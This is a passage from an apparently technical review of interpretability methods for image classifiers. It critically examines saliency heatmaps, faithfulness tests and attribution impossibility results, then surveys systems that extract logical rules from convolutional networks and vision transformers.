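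Heatmaps also leave out how parts combine. Suppose one network answers "truck" only if it detects both a wheel and a windscreen, and another answers "truck" if it detects either:

| Wheel | Windscreen | Network that needs both | Network that needs either |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | truck | truck |
| visible | covered | not a truck | truck |
| covered | visible | not a truck | truck |
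| covered | covered | not a truck | not a truck |

A heatmap that highlights the wheel and the windscreen is consistent with both a network that requires both parts and a network that requires either one. Rules distinguish them easily, since the first network needs one rule with two antecedents and the second needs two rules with one antecedent each. A method that covers one part at a time would do even worse on the second network, because covering either part alone doesn't change the answer. The method would therefore highlight neither part, although the answer depends on them.

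Patch rules can also require something to be absent, which is how the rule for a 9 excludes an 8.

### What does a region predict about the next image?

A heatmap contains no condition to check in the next photograph, so the viewer has to describe the highlighted region, and several descriptions may fit. If the region is a terrier's head, one person might choose "there is a dog's head" and another "there is brown fur". These two descriptions lead to different predictions for a photograph of a brown rug.

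Calculating a heatmap for each new photograph requires running the network, which already produces the answer. The heatmap may help explain that answer, but it isn't needed to predict it.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

All of this assumes that the region at least marks the right place. *There Is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which people easily confuse. A map is faithful if the parts it highlights affect the network's output, and plausible if it agrees with human intuition.

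*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests that a faithful map should pass. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network learned, so its maps should change substantially. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

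The two methods that passed were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Their maps hardly changed as the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Guided Grad-CAM is the sharper version of Grad-CAM from the human studies described earlier, so some of that sharpness probably came from the edges in the photograph.

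Even in 2018, the result depended on how the maps were compared. Measured by structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the pixel scores no longer matched the originals.

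Later work has made the tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, because its maps highlighted the right object and differed from those of a random network. The result probably differs from the earlier tests because an ordinary photograph often has one main object, so a method that only traces its edges marks much the same area as a faithful one.

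The choice of measure remains a problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity, citing a 2023 finding by Binder and others that such scores can stay deceptively high because some structure from the input survives the randomisation. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that after full randomisation of a vision transformer, one type of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, where 1 means the same pattern. Yet the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about the overlap expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the patches quite differently.

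Grad-CAM's original result has held up in at least one recent application. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM's maps became almost uniform after the network's last stages were randomised. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task.

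### Does removing the region change the answer?

A deletion test checks a map more directly. A program covers the parts of an image from most to least important and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the confidence curve. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order, so a larger area is better.

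In the sign-language study, deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area under the curve of 0.081 over 200 test images, compared with 0.211 for a random order. The paper concludes that the network relies on the highlighted region as evidence. That conclusion is too strong, because deleting pixels inside an outline of the hand first, drawn without any knowledge of the network, would probably beat random deletion too. The result supports the claim that the hand matters, but it is little evidence of which fingers, or which features of them, the network uses.

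The outcome also depends on what covers the deleted parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They used 116 test cases and four ways of removing patches. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and for the two best methods:

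| How the patches were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with an extremely dark value | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Replaced with an extremely bright value | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Replaced with the darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Left out of the transformer's calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

When patches were replaced with an extremely dark value, neither method was clearly better than a random order. That value lay outside the range of the test scans, so a few such patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were. Leaving patches out of the calculation avoids this problem, and both methods then did far better than a random order.

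Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but their figures support a weaker claim. The same two methods came first under all four ways of removing patches, and the differences between those two were well within the margins of error. Their lead over a random order varied most.

The study is also relevant to Rudin's objection. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, the area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, so Grad-CAM lost about four-fifths of its advantage over a random order. They also changed how they treated negative gradients when averaging, but the maps for different diagnoses evidently differed in ways that mattered. The objection fully applies to raw attention maps, which don't depend on a class and are therefore identical for every diagnosis.

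Good results on one task may not carry over to another. Ayyar and colleagues compared seven methods on vision transformers that classified photographs of Mexican buildings. Grad-CAM came last in the deletion test, with an area under the curve of 0.414, compared with 0.282 for the best method (lower is better). The MRI model was right on only 57% of its test cases, which is another reason to be cautious about generalising from it.

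Other researchers compare maps with outlines drawn by people. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, did this for 11 networks, five methods and three datasets. In most comparisons, the larger networks' maps did not fit the outlines better. Some networks predicted well although almost none of the highlighted area fell inside the outline. The network may have used the background, or the map may have been wrong, and an outline can't show which. The small size of some outlined areas could also be part of the reason. In one dataset, of chest X-rays with collapsed lungs, the outlined area covered only 1.4% of the image on average, so even a small error in position would miss it.

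### When the sufficient pixels look like nonsense

A faithful region may make no sense to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for small sets of pixels that were enough to keep a network confident in its answer. On CIFAR-10, their program removed one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced confidence least. This resembles the search for an anchor, but uses single pixels instead of segments.

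They then kept only 5% of each photograph, or about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. The results for one network, ResNet20, were:

| What the network received | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 92.5% |
| The selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| A random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |

Four people who tried to classify 100 such images from the selected pixels were right 19.2% of the time. Carter and colleagues call this behaviour overinterpretation: a network treats pixels as strong evidence for a class when a person would recognise nothing relevant in them.

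New networks trained only on the selected pixels also reached about 92.5% accuracy. Carter and colleagues infer that the pixels contain real statistical patterns in the dataset. But a network chose those pixels after processing the whole photograph, so their arrangement may reveal its answer and explain part of the accuracy. If it tended to keep pixels along the top for ships and along the bottom for frogs, a new network could learn to tell the two apart by the pixels' positions.

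It is also unclear whether the original network relies on those pixels when it has the whole photograph, because many different sets of pixels might be enough to produce the same answer. One ResNet18 network correctly classified 94.8% of the test images from the pixels selected with it, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% from the same pixels. A region that explains one network's answer may therefore not explain the answer of another network with the same design and similar accuracy.

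The experiment still undermines the common practice of judging maps by whether they look sensible. If a network can rely on scattered pixels, a faithful map should sometimes look like nonsense. A method designed to produce smooth, sensible regions could hide that reliance and lead people to trust the network more than they should.

### What can't pixel scores reveal?

Some methods give each pixel a positive or negative score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what people can infer from such scores. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

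- Completeness: the scores add up to the network's output for the image minus its average output for some baseline, often a black image.
- Linearity: if the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Grad-CAM doesn't have to satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

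Suppose an image has a single pixel with a brightness of 0.5, and the baseline is black, with a brightness of 0. Network A's output always equals the brightness. Network B's output rises to 0.75 at a brightness of 0.25 and then falls, passing through 0.5 at a brightness of 0.5. Both networks output 0 for the black image and 0.5 for the real one, so by completeness the pixel's score is 0.5 in both. But making the pixel slightly brighter would raise A's output and lower B's, and nobody could tell from the score which would happen.

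The theorem generalises this to images with many pixels. A user has to decide between two possible behaviours of the network near the image, such as "the output rises with this pixel" and "the output falls", using only the scores. Let the sensitivity be the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the second behaviour is the true one, and the specificity the guaranteed rate when the first is. Then

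specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing, since a coin toss achieves 50% on both. The proof makes two assumptions:

1. The pixel can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
2. The set of possible networks is rich enough that, whatever the behaviour near the image, some network combines it with straight-line pieces elsewhere that produce any desired score.

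Ordinary networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption for piecewise linear behaviours. Purely linear models don't meet it, but the scores give the right answer for them.

The guarantee has to hold for every possible network, so the methods may work better on trained networks than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of eight datasets. On three image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, every method they tried performed close to guessing, even the plain gradient, which the theorem doesn't cover. On tables, the gradient and some similar methods were sometimes much better than guessing. The researchers suggest that networks for tables may be simpler. Using pixels as features could also have contributed, because the tests changed one pixel at a time, and a single pixel rarely means much. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about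 whole regions, although the theorem itself extends to groups of pixels.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes the related argument that equally good models can rank strongly correlated features in opposite orders, so no single complete ranking can be faithful to all the models. Neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated. The two ResNet18 networks depended on different pixels, which is at least consistent with this argument.

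Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to choose a precise question and test it by running the network many times. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a diagnosis. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect an effect more than 90% of the time without any false alarms. At the same settings, their formula gives only five runs for a single pixel, so the number of runs rises quickly as the region grows.

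### Do highlighted regions help people?

Even a faithful map is of little use if people can't draw the right conclusions from it. In the Grad-CAM study, untrained people recognised the stronger of two networks. This is encouraging, but choosing between networks is a different task from predicting what one of them will do.

Other evidence is less direct. Ayyar and colleagues compared maps for 284 photographs of buildings with records of where people looked when they identified the building's style. The correlation was 0.49 for their own class-specific method and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. Agreement with human gaze makes a map plausible, but if a network relied on the sky, a faithful map would highlight the sky even if people looked at the building. Poolpol and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists considered attention-based maps useful, but this doesn't establish that the radiologists made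 fewer mistakes with them. Mirhaji and colleagues say the value of such methods to end users is still debated.

Images that the network classifies correctly are a poor test of whether a heatmap helps, because people can often guess the network's answer from the picture alone. Images that it misclassifies are a better test. If people with heatmaps predicted those mistakes more often than people without heatmaps, they would have learned something about the network from the highlighted regions.

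### Clues that have their own place

Regions are most useful for finding mistakes when the misleading clue and the object are in different parts of the picture. Carter and colleagues also applied their method to ImageNet, where on average 9% of a photograph was enough to keep a network at least 90% confident. For a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table. They included bamboo for a giant panda and sky for a traffic light. A reader can suspect that the network might fail on a panda in a bare enclosure without knowing which property of the bamboo mattered.

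The suspicion is also easy to test by replacing the bamboo, leaving the panda alone and seeing whether the answer changes. The same test works for a ruler beside a skin lesion or a dark corner in a photograph. Testing is much harder when the clue is part of the object. The highlighted region is the mole whether a network uses the mole's colour or its edges, so only a condition that specifies the colour would reveal that the network mistakenly relies on colour and ignores the edges.

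## Can features that ignore position replace pixels as the columns?

A rule that referred to filters instead of places in the picture could test a mole's colour with a filter that responds to brown surfaces. But a filter produces a grid of responses, which changes when the mole moves. A table needs a single entry per column, so a program has to reduce the grid to one value that stays the same wherever the mole is.

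### From a feature map to a column

ERIC, the system that Townsend and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by addition. For each filter, it adds up the absolute values of all the responses in the feature map:

s(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ | A(i, j) |,

where A(i, j) is the filter's response to image x at row i and column j. ERIC calculates this total for every training image and uses the mean of the totals as the filter's threshold. The filter's column is true for an image whose total exceeds the threshold and false for any other image.

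Suppose a filter has totals of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 on five training images, which gives a threshold of 4. On a new image, the filter's 4 by 4 feature map has a response of 6 in the top left and zeros elsewhere. The total is 6, so the column is true. If the object moves and the response moves to the bottom right, the total stays the same and the column is still true, so a rule that tests this column doesn't need a second version for the new position.

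Because most large CNNs skip positions, a small shift could still lower a total from 4.1 to 3.9 and make the column false.

Adding up the responses also loses information. Twelve weak responses of 0.5 have the same total as one strong response of 6, so the column can't distinguish one clear wheel from a faint wheel-like texture across most of the picture. Taking the maximum would separate these two cases, but it would give the same value for one clear wheel as for four.

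The total doesn't depend on an object's position, but it does depend on how large the object appears. If a car comes closer and fills four cells of the grid instead of one, with a response of 6 in each, the total rises from 6 to 24. If a distant car produces a single response of 3, the total is below the threshold, so the column is false even though the picture contains a car.

A false column therefore means "less than average", and the feature may still be present. If a filter responds to asphalt and every training image shows a road, its totals might all lie between 90 and 110. The column would then be false for about half of the images, even though they all contain asphalt.

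### Rules for road scenes

Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on photographs of five kinds of scene: desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets. They trained a separate VGG network on each of the ten possible groups of three kinds. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters, so each photograph became a row of 512 true-or-false entries. The rules came from a decision tree that learned to predict the network's answer from these rows.

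The table shows the group with the most accurate rules, the group with the least accurate rules, and the group in which the rules came closest to the network's accuracy:

| Scenes | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Rules | Possible range of fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 85.0% to 95.6% |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 60.5% to 78.7% |
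| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 62.9% to 99.9% |

The paper shows fidelity only in charts of averages, so the last column gives the limits that the two accuracies place on it. In the third group, the accuracies are almost equal, but the rules and the network could still disagree on more than a third of the photographs.

Across all ten groups, the rules were on average 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks on test images. They did no better on the training images, which were used to extract them. For driveways, forest roads and streets, the network was right on 97.9% of the training images and the rules on 73.4%, a larger gap than on the test images. ERIC's rules can't reproduce the network's answers even on training images because the true-or-false columns, or the small tree built on them, don't contain enough information. The patch rules for CIFAR-10,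 by contrast, matched the network perfectly on training images but failed on new ones.

All three groups that include both driveways and streets lost at least 10 points. This may be because both scenes contain houses, cars and trees, and differ in how much of each is visible and where, which the columns don't record.

The rules are easy to read. The best group's 25 rules have about five antecedents each and use only 33 of the 512 filters. This is partly because the settings limited each rule to six antecedents, and a tree with six levels of tests has at most 64 paths. Deeper trees gave higher accuracy and fidelity, but also more text to read.

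### Which layers give short rules?

Rules about the last convolutional layer don't explain what makes its filters respond, but ERIC can also extract rules that describe each filter in terms of the filters in the layer below. When Townsend and colleagues added these rules layer by layer, from the thirteenth down to the eighth, accuracy fell and the number of antecedents grew exponentially. Extracting rules from a single layer also generally worked better for later layers than for earlier ones.

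Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, studied this more systematically. They used M-of-N rules, which require at least M of N conditions to be true, like the earlier rule "if at least two of the three inputs are on". They measured a rule's complexity by its length when written out as an "or" of "and" clauses. A 3-of-4 rule expands to four clauses of three conditions, or 12 conditions. A 5-of-13 rule expands to 1,287 clauses of five, or 6,435. The paper puts these lengths on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1 and searches for the rule that minimises

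error + β · complexity,

where a larger β favours shorter rules. Repeating the search with different values of β shows how much accuracy each layer loses as its rules become shorter.

The results for the final layer, which computes the class scores, were good:

| Dataset | Accuracy with no penalty on length | Complexity | Accuracy with β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti (portraits) | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
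| MNIST (digits) | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

Accuracy here means how often a rule agrees with the network's unit, so it is a form of fidelity. The figures somewhat overstate how good the rules are because each output unit stands for one class. A rule that never predicts "7" agrees with the unit for 7 on about 90% of the digits. The short MNIST rules are still strong against that baseline, removing almost nine-tenths of the remaining disagreement.

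The inner layers were much harder to explain, especially the layer just before the last in the two MNIST networks trained from end to end, where longer rules didn't solve the problem. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many inputs to this layer each matter a little, so an accurate rule would have to include too many of them to be readable. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might find better rules. For a third network, whose early layers learned by reconstructing images, they report in the text that the final layer had no accurate rules either, although their abstract describes the final layers of such networks as highly explainable.

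These results apply to one layer at a time, with the network supplying the correct inputs to each rule. A chain of rules from the pixels to the class would accumulate errors. The short rules also use conditions such as "unit 41 is above 0.3", where unit 41 is in a dense layer and combines many filters and positions. ERIC avoids the difficult dense layer by treating everything between the filters and the answer as a black box.

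For a convolutional layer, Odense and d'Avila Garcez used only the position in each feature map that was most informative about the network's answer. In one example, this was a 5 by 5 patch centred near the top of the picture. The resulting rule describes what the filter does there, whereas ERIC's column summarises the whole map.

Their rules also disagreed with the network on digits altered to mislead it. The network misclassified all 1,000 altered digits, but the longest rules classified 376 correctly. The paper presents this as a possible defence against attacks. However, the rules failed to explain the network's output on at least those 376 images.

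### Better columns, or better rules?

*NeSyFOLD*, by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, keeps a CNN up to its last convolutional layer and replaces everything after it with a logic program. The program tests which filters are active and can include exceptions, as in "it is a street if the crowd filter is active, unless the grass filter is also active". It can print a justification for each of its answers, but this explains the original CNN's answer only when the two answers agree.

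Several filters may respond to the same thing, which gives a table several nearly identical columns. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) describes a version that first groups filters with similar feature maps. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two maps and ignores their overall strength. Maps of 2, 0, 0, 1 and 4, 0, 0, 2 have a similarity of 1, so their filters would share a group. This could also group filters that respond to different things in the same places, such as a dog's eyes and nose when both fall in one cell of a coarse grid.

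Another way to lose less information is to train the CNN to produce nearly true-or-false responses. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, did this by adding a term to the training objective. On average, their rule sets were 53% smaller and 9% more accurate than those of earlier methods, and came within 3% of a CNN's accuracy. But the rules explain a specially trained CNN, not one already in use.

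Vision transformers have no filters that scan the whole picture for one pattern, so they need another source of columns. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) add a layer that converts the transformer's attention-weighted patches into true-or-false units. They train the layer so that each unit responds to one visual concept, then use these units as the columns.

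#### Thousands of patterns for ResNet-50

Geng and colleagues applied a similar idea to a much larger problem. Their system, NeuroLogic, extracts rules from a ResNet-50 network already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The network's final layer receives the average of each 7 by 7 feature map. If no response is negative, this average is ERIC's total divided by 49, so it also ignores position.

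For each class, NeuroLogic selects the 15 averages that contribute most to the class score and gives each a threshold. It chooses the threshold t that maximises

share of the class's images at or above t + share of all other images below t.

If 80% of garbage truck images are at or above a threshold and 95% of other images are below it, the threshold scores 1.75 out of 2. A filter can have different thresholds for different classes, whereas ERIC has one threshold per filter.

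NeuroLogic then turns each combination of true and false found among the class's images into one "and" clause. Fifteen columns allow 32,768 combinations, but a class had only 236 on average. The rules classified 71.27% of images correctly, compared with 76.13% for ResNet-50. That accuracy is impressive for a thousand classes, but the rules use about 236,000 clauses in total. The paper doesn't report fidelity for ResNet-50, and the two accuracies are consistent with any fidelity from 47.4% to 95.1%.

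The paper also reports an experiment on MNIST with a fully connected network, whose columns do depend on position. Each of its early units compares the whole picture with a template, such as a 1 that leans left or a 1 that leans right. This network needed an average of 1,636.5 clauses per digit, almost seven times as many as an ImageNet class. Much of the difference arises because MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit and ImageNet about 1,300 per class. If both sets of clauses came from all the training images, there was one clause for every 3.7 MNIST images and one for every 5.4 ImageNet images. The position-free columns probably helped more than this modest advantage suggests, because photographs vary far more than centred digits.

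#### Patches as rows

In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) adapted a rule method they had developed for tables. Each row of the table describes a patch instead of a whole image. When an object moves by a whole patch, its description moves to a different row, but the columns keep their meaning.

They used a vision transformer to describe each of the 196 patches in an endoscopy image with 384 numbers. For each class of tissue, a clustering program then chose several typical descriptions, called prototypes. Each column records how similar a patch is to one prototype:

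similarity = 1 − (distance to this prototype / sum of distances to all prototypes).

If the distances to three prototypes are 2, 3 and 5, the similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The program rescales the similarities and labels each one low, medium or high. The rules are called fuzzy because the boundaries between these labels are gradual. A typical rule classifies a patch as abnormal if its similarity to an abnormal prototype is high and its similarity to a normal one is low. The program classifies the image as abnormal if at least half of its patches are abnormal.

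On one dataset of images from a swallowed camera, the method produced 35 rules with at most six conditions each. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability of scoring a random abnormal image above a random normal one, was 0.80, compared with 0.83 for each of two ordinary classifiers that used the same patch descriptions. On a second dataset, all three reached 0.99 when the transformer was trained on endoscopy images. When it was trained on ordinary photographs, the fuzzy rules reached 0.94 and the other two 0.99 and 0.97.

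Vasilakakis and Iakovidis report that the rules reproduce their classifier's decisions exactly. This follows from the design, because the classifier and the rules use the same similarities. This match doesn't show fidelity to the transformer, which is used here only to describe patches and makes no diagnosis that the rules could match.

The majority vote also prevents a small lesion's patches from deciding the answer alone. During training, the researchers labelled every patch of an abnormal image as abnormal, including patches of healthy tissue. They acknowledge that the prototypes may therefore represent a lesion's surroundings rather than the lesion itself.

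The three systems with published rule counts compare as follows:

| System | One row | What a column records | Rule performance | Comparison | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC | An image | Whether a filter's total is above its training mean | 69.6% to 90.3% accuracy | 81.5% to 94.7% for the networks | 25 to 36 |
| NeuroLogic | An image | Whether a filter's average reaches a threshold for the class | 71.27% accuracy | 76.13% for ResNet-50 | About 236 clauses per class |
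| Fuzzy prototype rules | A patch | Similarity to a typical patch | AUC of 0.80 | AUC of 0.83 for two other classifiers | 35 |

The systems separated three, 1,000 and two classes respectively, so their tasks are too different to rank them. But ERIC and the fuzzy rules show that a few dozen rules can be enough to classify photographs whose objects appear in different places. By comparison, there were about 6,000 pixel rules for centred digits.

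### Does the name match the filter?

ERIC's rules refer to filters by arbitrary letters, as in "LW and not SG". To make the rules readable, Townsend and colleagues named each filter by hand after looking at the ten training images that activated it most strongly. This turned the rule into "if there is a crowd and no grass, it is a street".

Three filters that responded mostly to streets were easy to name because they seemed to detect walls, cars and crowds. Others were harder to name, including one that the researchers called "grey" because some of its pictures had large grey areas. Another responded mostly to forests, but its pictures seemed to share an object in the centre: cars in two, a lake in another and planks of wood in a fourth. The researchers named it "TreesMisc" and suggested that it might detect a regularity that people have no word for.

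Even a convincing name is based on little evidence, because the ten images with the strongest responses are not typical of the column. The column is true for every image whose response is above the mean, and there may be hundreds or thousands of these. Suppose a filter is active on 1,000 training images, of which 600 show crowds and 400 show picket fences. If crowds produce the strongest responses, the top ten will all show crowds, and the name "crowd" will be wrong for 40% of the images on which the column is true.

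The worry is realistic because one unit often represents several concepts. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute this to superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. One response is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the units' activity using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Crowds and fences could then have separate features. The extra layer that Padalkar and Gupta add to vision transformers follows this idea. It should make columns easier to name, but a person still has to check each name.

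High fidelity is no evidence that the filters' names are right, because renaming the crowd filter "fence" would not change the rules' answers. It is also no evidence that "not" in a rule means the object is absent from the image. Townsend and colleagues show a forest road that both the network and the rules classified as a desert road. The rule required grass and no trees, but the photograph contains trees. There were probably too few to raise the tree filters above their means, so the rule applied even though its English translation was false.

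NeuroLogic includes a better check. A program finds the region where a filter responds most strongly, covers it, and runs the network again. If the filter's average drops below the threshold, the region was needed to keep the column true. People then look at the regions from many images and name what the regions have in common. But, as with a heatmap, this doesn't show which property of the region mattered.

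The names in the paper show how easily this goes wrong. Geng and colleagues first describe filter 1196 as responding to the surroundings of a garbage truck, such as the road, a lawn or nearby buildings, but a few paragraphs later they say it responds to the body of the truck. Their rule for the class is "tyres and truck body and truck head". If "truck body" refers to filter 1196 and the first description is correct, the rule depends partly on the background, which is the kind of mistake people hope an explanation will reveal.

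They also report that this rule describes 779 of 904 garbage trucks, and that "nose and ears and legs" describes all 892 English springers, a breed of dog. These figures measure how much of its own class each rule covers, not how many other images satisfy it. Most dogs have a nose, ears and legs, so the second rule should also cover many other breeds unless the filters detect something more specific than their names suggest.

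A rule can show its prototypes as pictures instead of naming them in words. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis illustrate each prototype with the real training patch closest to it, so a doctor can see an example of the tissue that a rule's condition refers to. This avoids a misleading label, but they have not yet tested the rules with clinicians.

Column names can be checked in the same way as rules. One could randomly sample images where a column is true and images where it is false, then ask people, without showing them the column's value, whether the named object is present. This would measure how often the name and the column agree, which none of these papers reports.

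### Choosing an expert's rule

The naming problem disappears if experts define the concepts first. FLUENT, which Mirhaji and colleagues designed to choose among experts' rules, trains a separate predictor for each concept. It scores each rule by how well the rule fits the predicted concepts and the classifier's label, allowing for how often each predictor is wrong.

Suppose there are two rules, "a sweat bee doesn't have a fuzzy body" and "a bumble bee has a fuzzy body", and half of all bees are fuzzy. The classifier answers "sweat bee", which it does for 90% of sweat bees and 10% of bumble bees. The concept predictor answers "fuzzy", which it does for 95% of fuzzy bees and 2% of others. The scores are:

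- sweat bee: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.009;
- bumble bee: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.0475.

FLUENT chooses the rule for bumble bees, which has 84% of the total score. The bee may well be a bumble bee, but that rule can't explain why the classifier answered "sweat bee".

There were many such disagreements in the experiments. On artificial images with three classes, one ResNet-50 classifier was right 39.0% of the time, while the class implied by FLUENT's chosen rule was right 85.3% of the time. Mirhaji and colleagues describe this as correcting the classifier's errors, but it also means that the rules and the classifier disagreed on at least 46.3% of the images, so the fidelity was at most 53.7%.

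An accurate classifier doesn't guarantee the right rule either. One version of ConvNeXt V2, a large CNN, had learned its features only by filling in hidden parts of images. A classifier trained on these features was right more than 94% of the time, but FLUENT chose the correct rule for only 54.0% of the images. The concept predictors were right just 56.9% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Classes in this test could have more than one rule. If each of the three classes had two equally common rules, guessing between the predicted class's rules would be right about 47% of the time, so the concepts added little. With another version of the network, which was also trained on labelled images, the concept predictors were right 93.3% of the time and FLUENT chose the correct rule 93.7% of the time.

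Even accurate concept predictors don't show that the classifier uses those concepts. The predictors are separate models trained on the same features, and Sawant and Krejčí point out that finding information inside a network doesn't explain how the network uses it. A bee classifier's features might record whether the legs are hairy while its answer depends on the flower in the background. FLUENT could then display a correct rule about hairy legs, but the classifier could still misidentify the same bee on a different flower.

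## Can a rule be written so that it applies at any position?

Each of ERIC's columns adds up a whole feature map, so its value doesn't depend on an object's position, but the sum also discards where the filter responded. Another solution is to keep the pixels or parts and change the language of the rules so that a condition can refer to a position without specifying which one.

### One rule for every placement

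The 729 rules for the bright 2 by 2 block all describe the same four pixels in different places. A first-order rule can describe them once by using variables for the row and column:

∃i ∃j [ B(i, j) ∧ B(i, j + 1) ∧ B(i + 1, j) ∧ B(i + 1, j + 1) ]

Here B(i, j) means that the pixel in row i and column j is bright, ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". In words, some pixel, its right-hand neighbour and the two pixels below them are all bright. On a 28 by 28 image, i and j each run from 1 to 27, so this one rule replaces all 729. On a 224 by 224 image, it replaces 49,729.

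The reduction in rules is even greater for the opposite class. A strip of 28 pixels has no bar if, for every i from 1 to 27, pixel i or pixel i + 1 is dark. That statement replaces 2,513 propositional rules. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives a practical example of a "for every" condition, in which a wheel rim passes inspection because all its blowholes are smaller than half a millimetre. Highlighting the blowholes would not convey that the rim passes because every one of them is below this limit.

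The range of a variable can also reflect the positions a network misses. The small network with a stride of two detected a single block in only 196 of the 729 placements. Restricting i and j to odd numbers gives one rule that matches this network exactly.

A shorter rule isn't necessarily quicker to check. A program may still have to try 729 positions, or 729 × 729 = 531,441 pairs of positions if the rule is about two patterns that move independently. But when the program finds a position that satisfies the rule, it can draw a box there, and the rule specifies what the box has to contain.

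### An image as a bag of patches

Multiple-instance learning handles this kind of data. Each case is a bag of instances, and the bag is positive if at least one instance is positive. Here the bag is an image and the instances are its 729 patches of 2 by 2 pixels.

The learner knows the label of each bag (the image) but not of each instance (a patch). If an image has no block, all 729 patches must be negative, but if it has one, the learner knows only that at least one patch is positive. A rule that needs only one matching patch would let a small lesion determine the image's label, unlike the majority vote in Vasilakakis and Iakovidis's endoscopy method.

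However, a single wrong match is then enough to misclassify an image. Suppose a patch rule wrongly matches one in every 1,000 patches that don't contain the object. If the errors were independent, 1 − 0.999⁷²⁹, or about 52%, of the images without the object would have at least one false match among their 729 patches. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the true share would probably be lower, but the patch rule still has to be much more accurate than the image classifier built on it.

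Rule extraction has an advantage over ordinary multiple-instance learning because a trained CNN's filters respond to every patch, and these responses serve as the missing patch labels. Decompositional methods can learn from the responses, but pedagogical methods can't.

### Learning a formula for each filter

Burkhardt and colleagues used these responses in a system called Deep Convolutional DNF Learner (DCDL). Its convolutional rules refer to positions within a filter, and a program slides them over the image the way a CNN slides the filter. TT-rules similarly reused a filter's formula along a table row.

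DCDL requires a binary network, in which every unit outputs one of two values, although the weights can be any numbers. The researchers first converted the images to black and white by dithering, which imitates shades of grey with patterns of black and white pixels. For colour images, they dithered each colour channel separately. The extraction then has four steps:

1. For each filter in the first layer, collect the patches it receives and its answers, and learn a DNF formula with up to 40 clauses that reproduces them.
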